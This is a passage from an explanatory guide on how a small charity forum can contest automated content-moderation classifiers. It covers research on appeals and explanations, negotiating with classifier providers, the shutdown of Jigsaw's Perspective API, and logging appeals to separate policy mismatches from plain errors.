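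She doubts this will be enough, since Meta apparently automates much of its complaint handling as well as its moderation. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to say who will examine the files and what role automation will play. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case doesn't mean it has found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content.

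Little evidence shows that an appeal makes people feel better about a decision. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, tested several forms of appeal in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made people see an automated moderation decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Many participants used their appeals to object to the purpose of the moderation, the use of automation and inconsistent enforcement, as well as the decision itself. A form that only lets users report that the classifier misclassified a post leaves no room for those objections. The experiment measured perceptions, though, and appeals are also worth having because they get wrongly removed posts restored.

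Explanations have better evidence behind them. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to see what users did after moderators removed something. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of a later removal, and explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. The study was observational, so communities that explain their removals may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the charity could safely automate its explanations. The explanations would have to give the actual reason, because telling the forum member not to sell drugs would not help her know what to post next time.

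Neumann and colleagues argue that appeals are part of a community's self-government. If so, a forum as small as the charity's could let members dispute a rule in the same place they dispute a removal.

### What a deployer can ask of its provider

The DSA's appeal articles don't cover the charity's own dispute, so the charity depends on whatever channels the provider offers. Microsoft has let Azure customers apply for modified content filters, and customers need its approval to turn filtering off. Approval wouldn't change how any category is defined, just as the ordinary switches and thresholds don't.

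Reporting a false alarm works best when the provider agrees that it is false. OpenAI corrected an early model that flagged "black women" because it considered the flag a mistake. Jigsaw itself published the finding that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Providers have much less reason to act when the complaint is about the policy itself, since the classifier did what they intended and other customers, such as schools, may want the rule.

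The charity should therefore sort its examples before it complains. It should send the provider the 50 false alarms from the audit that didn't fit the provider's definitions. Reporting the 130 that did fit would probably achieve nothing. For the 20 unclear ones, it should ask the provider what the definition means.

A paying customer can also try to negotiate contract terms that cover changes to the classifier. The most useful terms would be a fixed version for a stated period, a dated list of changes, and a few weeks in which the old and new versions both run. The charity could then run its 200 cases through both and choose a new threshold before losing the old version. A charity using a free service has little bargaining power.

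Downloaded weights solve this particular problem. The provider can't retrain or withdraw the copy on the charity's own machine, so the same message should keep getting the same score if the charity doesn't change the settings. But the provider also can't update that copy to recognize new slang, and the charity has to maintain the software around it.

A written policy makes it easier to switch classifiers. The charity can give the same text to another classifier that accepts written policies, though some verdicts will probably change because models apply the same wording differently. A deployer that has spent years tuning thresholds on one fixed-taxonomy classifier can reuse much less of its work when it switches.

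### The end of Perspective

Perspective is the clearest example of how depending on one provider can cause harm. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, and large publishers adopted it, including the New York Times and Vox Media. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and they attribute its success partly to habit. Once enough researchers had used it, using anything else made their results harder to compare.

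Users of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier had trouble contesting its policy because they couldn't be sure what the policy was. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. But the instructions for annotators required only one of these conditions, so a comment could be labeled toxic for rudeness alone. On a football forum where friendly insults keep the conversation going, for example, moderators could correctly complain that the published definition didn't cover those insults, but the model would still flag them because it was trained on the annotators' labels.

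Users also couldn't rely on hearing about changes. Jigsaw announced updates in a group but said it couldn't announce every one there. The retraining that halved the number of prompts labelled toxic also changed how 37 language models ranked on a toxicity benchmark, even though their answers hadn't changed.

According to Perspective API's closure notice, Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for new access or larger quotas after February, ahead of the shutdown on 31 December. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool, and a change in its own mission. Having customers as large as the New York Times was evidently not enough reason for Jigsaw to keep the service running.

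Forums that still use Perspective should score a sample of their old messages before the end of the year, as far as their quota allows. They can then run a replacement classifier on the same messages and find the threshold that flags a similar share. Researchers can use the Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues have publicly released for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Matching the old scores would preserve Perspective's mistakes, so a forum should treat the matched threshold as a starting point and adjust it using its own labels.

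### Turning appeals into evidence about the policy

Appeals are most useful to a deployer when it can add them up. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms look for trends in dispute bodies' rulings and use them to clarify policies, adjust thresholds and retrain moderators. The charity can do the same with its own appeals if it records a few facts about each flagged message:

- the classifier's version, the category or rule it returned, and the score
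- the version of the charity's policy and the threshold in force that day
- the reason the charity gave the user
- the outcome of any appeal, and the volunteer's reason for it

Suppose the volunteers decide 300 appeals in a month and reverse 188 of the removals. The overall reversal rate of 63% is much less useful than the breakdown.

| What the post contained | Appeals | Reversed | Share | Likely cause |
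|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-use advice | 110 | 104 | 95% | Policy mismatch |
| Account of the writer's own use | 60 | 48 | 80% | Policy mismatch |
| Invitation to split an order | 50 | 24 | 48% | Vague rule |
| Offer of drugs | 70 | 2 | 3% | None |
| Nothing about drugs | 10 | 10 | 100% | Plain error |

When volunteers reverse nearly every removal of one kind, the classifier is either enforcing a rule the charity doesn't have or repeating the same error. Rereading a sample of those removals under the provider's definitions will show which. Reversing about half suggests that the volunteers disagree with each other. The log can confirm this if one volunteer grants most appeals about split orders and another rejects most of them, in which case the rule needs rewriting.

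A low share is harder to interpret. The volunteers rejected nearly all the appeals about offers, which probably means the classifier recognises dealers, but they might be deferring to the classifier. To check, the charity can occasionally have a volunteer decide without knowing which posts the classifier flagged, as in the audit.

Version numbers help the charity trace a sudden rise in reversals to a classifier update. If the volunteers reverse 25 removals of safer-use advice in most weeks and 70 in the week after an update, the update is the likely cause, and the charity can check by rescoring some of the earlier posts with the new version. If the provider doesn't announce its updates, a jump like this may be the first sign of one. If the charity also edited its own policy that week, the log will show the edit, and the charity can test the two changes separately.

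The charity can then use a cluster in several ways. With a policy-reading classifier, it can add the exception to the policy text, or make it more prominent, and rerun the classifier on the reversed posts to see whether the verdicts change. With a fixed-taxonomy classifier, it can send flagged safer-use advice to a volunteer instead of removing it at once. It can also send the provider 104 similar cases with an explanation, which is harder to dismiss than one user's complaint, and add those cases to the test set it will use if it decides to leave the provider.

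The log would link named people to messages about illegal drugs, and someone could steal it or a court could demand it. The charity needs the rule, the versions, the score and the outcome for its statistics, but not the author's name. It could keep names only as long as an appeal is possible, then delete them and strip identifying details from any messages it keeps as test cases.
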